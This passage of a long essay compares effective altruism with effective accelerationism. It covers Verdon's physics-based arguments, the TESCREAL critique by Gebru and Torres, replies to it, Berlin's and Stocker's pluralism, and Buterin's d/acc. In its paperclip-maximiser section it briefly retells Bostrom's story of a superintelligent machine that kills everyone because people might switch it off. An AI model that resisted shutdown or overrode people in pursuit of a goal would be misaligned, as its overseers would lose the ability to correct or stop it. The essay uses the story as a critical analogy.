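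One accelerationist reply is that resistance is futile. "You don't actually have the power to stop progress," Verdon told Hsu. But delaying something inevitable can still be worthwhile, which is why doctors treat cancer even though everyone dies eventually. And if progress really were unstoppable, it wouldn't need a movement to defend it. Verdon's fuller view is that things tend to improve over a long enough time, with setbacks, and that people can at least avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way. This is more sensible, but it treats suffering as something that matters, and shortly before, he had said that suffering is not even objective from the standpoint of physics.

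Verdon's other reply, "accelerate or die", is much better because it starts from something people already value. Nearly everyone wants something to last, whether their family, language or country. If whatever stops growing dies out, they have a reason to grow. Verdon points to cautious companies that lose to inventive ones. He also imagines a stagnant civilisation that can't deflect an asteroid, to argue for getting richer and more capable as soon as possible. Greaves and MacAskill had used asteroids to argue for spending on the far future.

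The slogan isn't always true. Verdon told Hsu that technological optimists are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas, while pessimists select themselves out of the gene pool. Hsu joked that people who don't want to accelerate can always join the Amish. Yet the Amish, who avoid much modern technology, double their population about every twenty years, which makes them considerably fitter by Fisher's measure than the people of San Francisco.

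The slogan "accelerate or die" also doesn't specify what would survive. Verdon acknowledges that a lineage that stands still becomes unfit, while one that changes very quickly loses its connection to what it used to be. He expects some people to redesign their genes, others to merge with machines, and some machines to carry on without people. If those machines did best, acceleration would have failed anyone who wanted human grandchildren. When Hsu raised this, Verdon answered that every group naturally wants to preserve itself and that he was trying to look at the whole system from outside it. Taking that outside view is a moral choice, a little like the effective altruist's refusal to favour compatriots, and thermodynamics doesn't require it.

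### Entropy or free energy?

In February 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, a three-hour debate between Verdon and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy asked exactly what e/acc was trying to maximise. According to a viewer's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Verdon said that e/acc aimed to maximise free energy, not entropy.

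Leahy then asked whether e/acc should want to collapse the "false vacuum". Some physicists think that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If something tipped it into a lower one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, releasing enormous energy and destroying everything it reached. The viewer thought the question was in bad faith because any goal looks absurd when pushed far enough. A commenter replied that Leahy was trying to find out what Verdon's position implied.

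Verdon can reasonably answer that energy nobody survives to use isn't energy that civilisation has captured, so he can oppose both vacuum collapse and forest fires. But capturing energy for use, though a more sensible goal than producing entropy, has less support from the physics. Near the start of the founding notes, Jezos and bayeslord say the universe favours matter that turns free energy into entropy. When they later give advice, they want civilisations to turn it into "utility". Crooks's equation includes entropy but has no term for usefulness.

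By the same viewer's account, Leahy also said he valued happiness and friendship more than growth. Verdon asked why he liked friendship and answered that evolution had built it into people, and Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The viewer thought this was unfair, and it may have been, because someone can explain where a value came from without making that mistake. The mistake is to conclude that the value matters only as a means to whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution probably gave people a desire for sex because it leads to children, for example, but couples who use contraception aren't making an error.

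On practical questions, Verdon was more moderate than his slogans. He eventually agreed that banning some technologies might be right. He accepted that institutions need to improve but thought it far too early to slow AI down. Leahy compared continuing without a plan to rolling dice repeatedly until one roll kills everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* criticises Verdon for repeatedly switching between modest and bold claims. It also notes that Verdon briefly admitted that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake.

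### How Verdon states the view in 2026

Verdon still uses physics to argue for acceleration. On 25 March 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants to accelerate more selectively. According to the episode notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), they turned to thermodynamics within the first ten minutes and discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration.

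He was more exact in July, when he told Hsu that capturing free energy is a much better measure of civilisation's progress than pleasure and pain. He argued that pain is just a rough signal that a creature may not survive, so it makes more sense to measure survival directly. He thinks that trying to maximise pleasure leads to slot machines, drugs and "TikTok, brain rot". Many effective altruists would also dislike that future, and MacAskill and Pummer's definition doesn't require them to equate well-being with pleasure.

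Verdon measures civilisation as a whole on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by their energy use. In Carl Sagan's later version, a civilisation's rating is K = (log₁₀P − 6) / 10, where P is its power use in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives a rating of roughly 0.73. Using ten times as much would add only 0.1. Verdon advises young people to look for whatever they can do to move civilisation up the scale fastest.

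But near the end of the recording, when the film-maker Lei Huang asked Verdon what he was proudest of, he called intelligence "the ultimate good", and his own work shows how energy use could fall without any loss of intelligence. His company, Extropic, is developing chips that he hopes will produce 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt. If they worked, a data centre could do the same thinking with one ten-thousandth of the electricity. That would be a triumph of engineering, but it would move civilisation slightly down the Kardashev scale. Verdon deals with this by calculating total intelligence as the power civilisation uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. He expects people to use better chips to think more rather than to save electricity.

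Elsewhere in the interview, Verdon said that he was trying to maximise how long civilisation holds together. That goal could conflict with maximising both energy use and intelligence. A civilisation that doubled its energy use every decade might not last as long as one that grew slowly and checked each new technology first. Verdon would answer that the slower one is more likely to die, but that is a prediction about history and doesn't follow from the definition of free energy.

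### What slowing down costs

In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Andreessen said he wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist. He thought most accelerationists, on the left or the right, wanted to speed things up to break them, whereas he simply thought people needed more material progress.

Andreessen made the argument at length in his manifesto that October. VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto, names enemies including ESG, trust and safety* summarises his view that technology is the solution to most of the world's problems and that free markets drive it forward. Fortune (2023) quotes his hope that AI and energy will become so cheap that "all physical goods become as cheap as pencils". Jones (2023) reports that he also thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion and grow further as people settle other planets.

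History supports this argument. In 1800 roughly four in ten of the world's children died before they were five, and today about one in twenty-five does. Vaccines, sewers, fertiliser and the wealth to pay for them account for much of the difference. Small changes in growth also add up. Over fifty years, income per person rises by about 64% if it grows at 1% a year, and by 169% at 2%. Growth doesn't always make people better off, but this record is good reason to think that slowing down would do some harm.

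Delay can lead to deaths. Suppose an AI system designs a drug that would save 100,000 people a year. A regulator who holds it up for three years lets 300,000 people die, though their families may never know that a drug could have prevented the deaths. According to a hostile summary from the Genetic Literacy Project, Andreessen accuses anyone who opposes unrestricted AI development of having blood on their hands.

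Verdon thinks AI would speed up discovery because breakthroughs arrive at random, at a rate that depends on how many capable minds are working at once. If each mind had a one-in-a-hundred chance of a breakthrough in a given year, a hundred minds would make about one a year and 10,000 would make about a hundred. He hopes enough artificial minds could finally make nuclear fusion practical.

The argument works best for technologies whose dangers are small compared with their benefits. It is a poor reason for keeping lead in petrol, an example that Leahy and Verdon discussed, because removing the lead did not require slowing down medicine. AI is a harder case because the same technology might both cure diseases and cause a catastrophe.

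People who agree completely about the value of growth could still disagree about delaying advanced AI if they disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk of AI killing everyone. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, so a one-year delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. In a world of about 8 billion people, the delay would still save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than a quarter of one percentage point. Someone should therefore want to wait if they think the delay would reduce the risk by a full point, but not if they think it would reduce it by only a tenth of a point.

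Verdon doubts that a pause would reduce the risk. He told Hsu's colleague John Greer, who was filming a documentary, that even if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would secretly carry on. He also said that current AI systems have little or no interest in preserving themselves, because they start up, do some work from a set of notes and shut down. And he thinks that fear of AI makes disaster more likely, just as researchers who study dangerous viruses might let one escape. That can happen, but worrying about disasters also prevents them. Planes are safe today largely because engineers spent decades thinking about crashes.

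## The critics who see one ideology in two movements

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued for several years that effective altruism and accelerationism belong to one ideology. Torres regards the fight between the two movements as a family dispute. Other critics agree, but they mean different things. Some mean that the movements have the same origins, some that they want the same future, and some that they reason in the same way. Only the complaint about reasoning concerns maximising a single value, since two movements can share origins and goals without either of them doing that.

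### The same ancestors

In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper in the journal First Monday on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for seven movements, roughly in the order they appeared. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Extropians were the organised transhumanists of the late 1980s and 1990s, and most were libertarians. Singularitarians expect technology to advance too fast for people to follow, and cosmists hope to spread minds through the universe and redesign it. Rationalists, who gathered around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to improve human reasoning. The last two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

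Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), they read what leading figures had written, followed investigative reports about who funded whom, and studied the history of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They concluded that the ambition to build AGI descends from eugenics through transhumanism.

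The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, is one link to eugenics. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres points out that Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Eugenicists of his time could change the population only slowly, by influencing who had children. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it possible to imagine "improving" people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see the TESCREAL movements as a second wave of eugenics.

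They also argue that the old prejudices persist. Torres cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the extropians' mailing list. Bostrom later apologised, but Torres thought the apology didn't go far enough. Bostrom also wrote that it might threaten humanity's future if intellectually talented people had too few children. A former effective altruist told Vox that the movement's leaders had tested a system for scoring members that took off points for an IQ below 120.

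The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) notes in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* that Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, four years before the movement chose its name. Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009, the year he co-founded Giving What We Can. Accelerationists have similar connections. The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, recalls the extropians, and he says that e/acc contains "pinches of cosmism".

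These connections are real, but they are only part of where EA came from. Singer's drowning child argument has nothing to do with intelligent machines, and a donor who buys malaria nets because of it isn't drawing on Huxley. An idea's origins are also weak evidence of whether it is right. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Jezos and bayeslord borrowed, was an enthusiastic eugenicist, and medical researchers everywhere still use his statistical methods. The IQ scores are more damaging than these historical connections because they concern how effective altruists treated people. But they are evidence of prejudice, and people can be prejudiced however many values they hold.

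Gebru and Torres's most practical objection is about safety testing and doesn't depend on the movements' historical links to transhumanism. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but a company that sells a system for every purpose cannot list everything the system must do safely. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with well-defined uses instead.

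### Nearly the same future

Torres wrote about e/acc in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. Torres imagines a five-foot-wide map of ideologies. EA and accelerationism would be about an inch apart, while AI ethics, which deals with harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, would be about three feet away.

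Torres has plenty of evidence for this. MacAskill writes that if future people live well enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, and concludes that there is a moral case for settling space. Jezos and bayeslord also want people to spread beyond Earth. MacAskill and Verdon both consider stagnation a serious danger. Ord proposes a new top level for the Kardashev scale, for a civilisation that uses all the energy in the accessible universe. He puts its power use at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which is about 4.1 on Sagan's version of the scale. Humanity today is at 0.73.

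They also agree that the inhabitants of this future need not be human. Jezos and bayeslord say they differ from transhumanists because they have no loyalty to biological bodies, but Torres replies that most transhumanists don't either. Ord thinks keeping humanity as it is forever might waste much of its potential. But both sides want the future to contain conscious beings. Bostrom counts it as a catastrophe if unconscious machines replace people, and Verdon and a colleague call the loss of all consciousness the worst possible outcome.

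Some people who fear AI cheerfully accept the comparison. When someone on Twitter asked what to call an accelerationist about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few other dangers, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's research institute answered "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, said he was basically e/acc about everything except building human-level AI. Yudkowsky's institute itself set out in 2000 to speed up AI's arrival.

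Torres therefore sees the movements as differing mainly over how likely AGI is to destroy humanity, and so over whether governments should regulate it. That is a substantial disagreement, even between movements that want the same future.

Torres also says the ultimate goals differ slightly, since accelerationists want to maximise energy use and longtermists want to maximise value. Torres thinks this matters little because using more energy may be the best way to create more value. That holds only if life in the future is good. A civilisation that captured the energy of a whole galaxy would rank very high on the Kardashev scale even if most of its inhabitants were miserable. It might still be worse than nothing by MacAskill's standard, because he values a larger population only if people live well enough.

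The comparison also leaves out much of EA. Torres says that "longtermism" would be a more accurate label for the people in the dispute, because EA also includes many who work on poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI. GiveWell's malaria grants, for example, don't depend on any vision of humanity's future in space. So Torres makes a good case that many longtermists and accelerationists hope for a similar future, but not that everyone in EA does.

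### Cover for the industry

Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, thinks that both movements mostly help people in the technology industry feel good about what they wanted to do anyway. She complains that each can justify almost any course of action. An effective altruist might take a job with a weapons company because a high salary allows larger donations, then hire a cleaner and order takeaways every night to free up more time for earning. An accelerationist can treat almost any restriction as an attack on future cures.

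White's best example is a manor house near Oxford that an EA organisation bought for £15 million (about $19 million) to hold conferences. Torres (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that one defence of lavish spending on recruitment was that it might attract the next Sam Bankman-Fried. Suppose such a donor would give $2 billion. If the house raised the chance of finding one by one percentage point, it would bring in $20 million on average and pay for itself. If it raised the chance by half a percentage point, it would lose $9 million on average. Nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities, so people who want the house can easily persuade themselves that it is worth the price.

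This is a weakness of reasoning from expected value, but people also excuse themselves without such reasoning, as when a churchgoer decides that God wants him to have a bigger house. White acknowledges that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly, so the philosophy evidently leads some people to restrain themselves, even though others use it as an excuse.

She also argues that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from what AI is already doing to low-paid data workers, artists and people whom biased algorithms misjudge. In 2023, both movements assumed that extremely capable AI was close, and AI has since advanced so quickly that this forecast no longer looks merely convenient. But even if the forecast is correct, a company can use it to draw attention away from current harms, and a newspaper with one technology reporter has to choose which story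 to cover.

Her argument fits accelerationists better than effective altruists. Investors in AI companies plainly benefit when governments leave those companies alone. They benefit less obviously from a movement that asks governments to test, license or pause their products, although warnings that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Someone who gains from a belief may still be right, just as dentists who profit from dental care are right to recommend it.

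### The maximiser in the mirror

Some critics use one of AI safety's own thought experiments against effective altruists. In Bostrom's story, the owner of a paperclip business tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as it can. The machine improves the factory, then takes over other factories, and finally kills everyone because people might switch it off. A harmless goal leads to disaster because it differs slightly from what people want and the machine is powerful enough to overrule them.

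These critics argue that a movement can have the same two features: its members choose a goal, such as world happiness, and then seek money and influence to pursue it. If the goal is slightly wrong, the mistake hardly shows while the movement is small. An archer whose aim is one degree off misses by about 17 centimetres at ten metres, and may still hit the target, but misses by 1.7 metres at a hundred. Similarly, a small mistake in the goal would have much larger effects if the movement became able to redirect a large part of the world's resources.

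Even people with similar goals would come into conflict. A machine built to make only blue paperclips would need factory space for dye, while a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would need that space for more paperclips. Similarly, a committed longtermist may come to think that money spent on malaria nets could have protected humanity from extinction, while someone who cares most about animals may think that supporters of both causes are neglecting chickens. Each would find the others' success disappointing, and people who share none of these priorities might find it alarming.

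The critics also worry about things that nobody can measure. In a thought experiment, a brain tumour gradually takes away a woman's feelings, her sense of colour and her attachment to her own life. She stops caring about holidays and restaurants, leaves a job she loved for one that pays twice as much, and gives away far more. When a surgeon offers to remove the tumour, she refuses, because a cure would make her less generous. She made the right choice if all that matters is how many malaria nets she funds. Most people would still think she had suffered a terrible loss, and that she had lost more than happiness, because they wouldn't want to lose the ability to feel grief either.

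This is the clearest version of the charge that maximising one value destroys others. The critics who make it accept that effective altruism does a lot of good as long as it is too weak to remake the world. They think it becomes dangerous as it gains power, so they suggest that it disband, limit its own funding and lobbying, or deliberately encourage its members to disagree about what is good.

The argument goes too far if it means that every slightly wrong goal leads to disaster, because whether it does depends on how the things people value are connected. EA is also less like a machine than the story suggests, since its members argue constantly, its funders split their budgets between causes, and MacAskill treats his account of the good as provisional. An effective altruist could also reply that the woman with the tumour lost well-being in any sensible meaning of the word, since a life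 without colour or love isn't a good one. But the more "well-being" includes, the harder it is to measure, and the less anyone can learn about it by counting malaria nets.

Verdon seems easier to criticise, since energy capture is a measurable quantity and he tells people to increase it. He would answer that e/acc has no central machine, only competing companies and states that keep each other in check. Competition might stop any one of them from taking over, but it wouldn't stop them all from neglecting the same thing, just as factories that share a river can all pollute it.

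### Crary's objection to ranking everything

Crary had attacked EA before e/acc existed. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Radical Philosophy, 2021), she accepted that people who judge acts by their consequences may value several different things. But she objected to the idea that an impartial observer could rank all the results and find the one with the most good.

Suppose a man dies owing a builder £5,000, and his daughter is settling the estate. The same money would buy enough malaria nets to save a child. MacAskill and Pummer would let her pay the builder, because their definition of effective altruism includes side-constraints, but they would probably say that paying him does less good than buying the nets. Crary would reply that if the daughter ought to pay the debt, then paying it is the best thing she can do, and there is no neutral viewpoint from which buying the nets would be better.

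Crary takes this partly from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that helping others is one aim within morality, not an outside standard for judging the rest. Giving people what they are owed is another. Crary thinks it takes experience and a trained sensitivity to see which aim matters in a particular case, just as it takes a trained ear to notice that a violin is flat. In her view, anyone who tries to set aside every personal viewpoint loses the ability to see what is at stake.

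Crary thinks the search for an impartial ranking also leads effective altruists to favour whatever they can count. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by EA's standards, gave its top two ratings to nine organisations. At least eight dealt mainly with farmed animals. Of those eight, six worked mostly to improve conditions within industrial farming, and only two mostly to change the food system. The evaluators said they were more confident about the short-term effects of welfare reforms. Crary argues that this disadvantages groups that try to change public attitudes, even though their work could matter more.

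Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo reply that effective altruists can learn to assess political movements too, with help from history and social theory. That answers the complaint about the ratings, since better evidence could lead to different grants, but Crary's deeper objection remains, because she doubts that anyone can judge a movement for justice by adding up its effects.

Crary's objection is strongest when somebody has to compare very different goods, such as repaying a debt and saving a stranger. It is much weaker when a donor has already decided to prevent malaria deaths and wants to know whether $1 million will save more children in Borno or Togo. Much of GiveWell's everyday work consists of such comparisons. Crary allows that people can speak of better and worse results when they are trying to help others.

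Crary's argument is also broader than the charge that EA has only one value. A funder who cared about health, freedom and beauty, and gave each a weight, would still produce the single ranking she rejects. Although she was writing about effective altruists, her argument also applies to Verdon's attempt to look at the whole system from outside, because she doubts that anyone can see what matters from there.

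### Brennan's reply

The writer Ozy Brennan gives the fullest answer to Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders follow conversations in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree on nearly everything about AI, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will shape the future and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Republicans and Democrats would likewise seem alike to a medieval peasant, since both believe in elections and free speech.

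But shared assumptions don't make people agree about everything else. Brennan knows effective altruists who worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism, and complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted all seven. The paper Torres wrote with Gebru is more careful. Globaia notes in a guide to the paper that not everyone connected with these ideologies holds all their views. In Truthdig, however, Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven as a "TESCREAList". Torres applies the label to Bankman-Fried, Musk and Vitalik Buterin, who disagree about a great deal.

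Brennan also thinks that Torres takes thought experiments too literally. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Moral philosophers invent cases like this to test their principles, and nobody will have to make that choice. Effective altruists tend to be more conventional when they face real decisions. 80,000 Hours has consistently advised people against harmful jobs, and funders such as Open Philanthropy support people alive today as well as future generations.

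Torres fears that anyone who expects trillions of future people will sacrifice the living for them. Brennan replies that people who work on AI risk usually expect powerful AI within decades, and few of them are acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. This is a good answer to part of the worry about fanaticism. If someone thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing the 8 billion people alive now, that is 400 million expected deaths, which would be a good reason to act even if no one were ever born again.

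Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument to its strangest conclusions "getting off the crazy train". One person gets off before accepting that a huge population of barely happy people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Another works on preventing pandemics and gives a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Brennan thinks this is sensible, because someone who concludes that genocide is justified has almost certainly made a mistake. But Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to get off, and that effective altruists get uncomfortable when asked how they chose.

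Brennan doesn't mention eugenics, and so leaves Gebru and Torres's historical argument unanswered. Brennan concedes much of what Torres says about the movements' common assumptions about the future, but shows that many individuals don't accept all of them. Brennan also has good evidence that most effective altruists don't try to maximise one value regardless of the consequences. But Brennan relies on their good sense to stop them and can't find a rule that would, so this evidence is less reassuring about the principle of maximising than about the people.

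The end of Brennan's essay is less useful as a defence. Torres has called for slowing or stopping technological innovation, and Brennan answers by pointing to the huge fall in child deaths. This is a powerful objection to stopping all innovation, but neither Crary's argument nor the story of the paperclip machine depends on Torres's opinion of technology.

### The argument in 2026

The TESCREAL thesis has gained political supporters. In September, Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) urged people who work on technology policy to confront what she called the "cult of AI". She acknowledged that the acronym puts off some of her colleagues and suggested using other names. In November, Torres's *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) described plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" that would try to influence progressives newly elected to Congress.

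Torres also warned in September that Anthropic's coming share sale would send billions of dollars to EA. Torres called the company "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the first effective altruists, a label that Amodei hasn't adopted. Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, someone who owned a thousandth of the company and gave away half would give $875 million, more than half of what effective altruists have ever directed through GiveWell. A few such donors could change what EA is able to do, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists, and that kind of growth is what worried the critics who compare EA to a paperclip machine.

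Other critics worry more about who will inherit the future. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over from people. Williams complains that effective altruists are too open to such a handover, but the complaint applies at least as well to the founders of e/acc. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, blames utilitarianism. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that many people who develop AI lean towards maximising total well-being and might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful machines.

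An example with invented figures shows why he is worried. If 8 billion people have 10 units of well-being each, the total is 80 billion. A trillion happy machines with 20 units each would have 20 trillion. A plan with a 90% chance of killing everyone for nothing and a 10% chance of creating the machines would therefore be worth 2 trillion units on average. Someone who cared only about total well-being would prefer that gamble to leaving things as they are.

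But the same person would have a good reason to wait. If another fifty years of research raised the chance of success from 10% to 50%, the plan would be worth 10 trillion units, and fifty years of delay would lose far less than that if the machines could last for millions of years. So a utilitarian with these hopes should normally want to go slowly, and would gamble now only if waiting seemed impossible or useless. Hendrycks's warning therefore applies best to utilitarians who are convinced they are in a race.

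*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised Hendrycks as well informed and said that effective altruists must be ready to answer him. It also noted that he extends his warning, to a lesser degree, to accelerationism. A commenter on the post objected that he treats impartial utilitarianism as false because he dislikes where it leads, and that slave owners would also have disliked its conclusions. The objection is partly fair, since people often reject a principle because it threatens their interests. But the cases differ in an important way, because abolition freed people who already existed, whereas the gamble Hendrycks describes would risk the lives of existing people for the sake of machines that don't exist.

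The Trump administration attacks only EA and has said much less about philosophy. Mathur describes a post of 16 September in which an account linked to the Department of War showed Trump with a raised fist and promised that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". On the opposite side of politics, Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, accuses effective altruists of wanting money spent on threats such as asteroids instead of on saving poor people's lives. This is a fair worry about strong longtermism, but it describes the movement poorly because EA has spent so much on malaria.

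Neither attack has much to do with maximising. The administration objects to people who want to slow down American AI, and it would presumably object just as strongly to someone who wanted the same delay for several unrelated reasons.

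## The case for many goals and many centres of power

Some people reject both movements but share accelerationism's enthusiasm for technology and effective altruism's desire to help strangers. They don't think any single goal or institution should set everyone's direction. The best known is Vitalik Buterin, who debated Verdon in March 2026. The philosophical case for this position is decades older than either movement.

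### Berlin and the perfect society

In a 1958 lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that the things people rightly value can conflict, and that clever thinking can't always remove the conflict. A government coming out of a civil war, for example, can lose something important even if it chooses wisely. Putting every killer on trial may restart the fighting, while granting an amnesty means the victims' families will never get justice.

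Many earlier philosophers assumed that all true values must fit together in the end. Berlin thought this belief had helped to excuse enormous cruelty. If a perfect society is possible and would last for ever, almost any sacrifice to reach it is justified. Anyone who resists must be ignorant or wicked, since no true value can be on their side. People who believe they know how to achieve this society may feel entitled to force everyone else to comply.

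Strong longtermists take something like the first step when they weigh present costs against a trillion trillion future lives. The other steps don't follow from it. Effective altruists usually say they are unsure what is good, and a donor who pays for an asteroid search isn't forcing anyone to do anything. Berlin wrote that utilitarian solutions are sometimes wrong but more often do good. His warning applies to people who are certain they are right and have the power to impose their views.

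Isaiah Berlin also argued, in his 1953 lecture *Historical Inevitability*, that the belief that history is heading somewhere and nobody can stop it lets people avoid responsibility for their choices. An official who evicts a village can say that history made it unavoidable. Verdon's "will of the universe" offers the same excuse, although he also wants people to avoid causing unnecessary suffering.

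### Stocker's doubts about maximising

Berlin was worried about tyrants, but in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990) the philosopher Michael Stocker raised difficulties about maximising that affect even everyday decisions, such as how to spend a Sunday.

Suppose a woman has eight free hours and enjoys both playing music with friends and walking alone. To maximise the value of that time, she needs to know how good each mix of the two would be. She can't find out by scoring each hour and adding the scores, because an hour's value depends on what surrounds it. A solitary walk after a noisy rehearsal might be the best part of her day, while the same walk at the end of a lonely week might be miserable. Philosophers call something an organic whole if its value differs from the sum of its parts' values.

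She could score whole days instead, but she would have to imagine two days, judge which was better and give that one the higher number. Stocker argues that people's grasp of what is good often depends on such judgements about what is better. If so, the numbers only record a judgement she has already made, and telling her to pick the highest one doesn't help her make it. A theorem shows that anyone whose trade-offs are consistent can be described as maximising a single function. Stocker can accept this, because a function that describes someone's choices needn't guide them.

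His point about wholes matters for claims such as MacAskill's that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good if people live well enough. Here MacAskill treats a civilisation's value as the sum of the lives in it. Someone who thinks a civilisation is more like the woman's Sunday, whose value isn't the sum of its parts, has no reason to expect the value to double.

### Direction as well as speed

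Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen's manifesto and ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. He agrees with much of the manifesto. He thinks delaying technology by even a decade would be extremely harmful, and that American drug regulators are far too slow. But he thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that following the formula "maximize profit" won't automatically lead in the right direction.

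His evidence comes from the environment. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Competition alone would have rewarded a firm for selling fridges containing those chemicals, because it kept all the profit and suffered almost none of the damage. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) argues that Buterin's essay doesn't explain how markets would have to change, and mentions a price on carbon as one model. Even so, he prefers the essay to e/acc's enthusiasm for markets because it is "not a totalizing vision".

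Buterin is more worried about AI than about other technologies. He takes seriously the possibility that it could kill everyone, and he also fears that it could give rulers more control. Even a despot can't watch everybody, which is the point of the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away". But in 2023 OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin thinks AI could similarly let a board of five people control a whole country. Dictators have also always needed human soldiers to obey them, and robot soldiers would remove that check.

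He therefore distrusts plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, takes this as a criticism of both camps, and his examples support that reading. He calls OpenAI's board, which was meant to keep the company safe, undemocratic and unaccountable. He also objects to accelerationists' enthusiasm for military technology, because they seem to assume that the United States will always be the strongest country and a good one.

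### How Buterin sorts technologies

Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. It means speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power, rather than all technologies alike. The link between defence and decentralisation comes partly from an experiment with online fundraising. Gitcoin, a platform that let the public steer grants to projects, had paid some Twitter influencers whom many users disliked. At Buterin's suggestion, it let people pay to reduce a project's grant as well as to increase it, and lots of people hated the change.

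Buterin concluded that large groups are much better at rewarding what they like than at punishing what they don't. Mob justice is the familiar example of groups punishing badly, and it is one reason even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a small board. There is less need for punishment if people can protect themselves. More secure computers reduce governments' need to hunt down individual hackers, and faster vaccine development reduces the need to go after people who spread a disease.

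In a 2025 follow-up, translated into Chinese as *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, he describes two preferences, each of which matters separately: for technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm, and for technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it.

| | Spreads power | Concentrates power |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defence** | Air filters that any school can install | A camera network that only the police can use |
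| **Helps attack** | A cheap kit for designing viruses | A robot army that obeys one ruler |

Only the air filters satisfy both preferences. Buterin says he wants defence that is more like democratic Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it, than like a feudal lord's castle. A castle also keeps invaders out, but the lord decides who may come in.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) restates the second preference as favouring technology that a small group can deploy over technology that needs a big one. That sounds similar, but spreading power is safe only when the power is hard to misuse, and the restated preference would wrongly favour the virus kit, which a small group could also use.

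*My techno-optimism* gives many examples of defensive technology. Some would make ordinary life less dependent on long supply chains, which matters because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts. Others, such as zero-knowledge proofs, protect information. These cryptographic methods can let someone prove they are a citizen of a country without revealing their identity.

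Modest defences against disease can make a large difference. If each infected person infects three others, the tenth round of infection has about 59,000 cases. If air filters, masks and quick tests together cut transmission by 70%, each infected person would infect an average of only 0.9 others, and the outbreak would die out without anyone ordering a lockdown. Buterin also described a much worse case to 80,000 Hours in 2024, an engineered plague in which each person infects 18 others. Stopping it would require cutting transmission by more than 94%, which is why he also wants sewage monitoring to detect outbreaks early and vaccines that people can make locally within a month.

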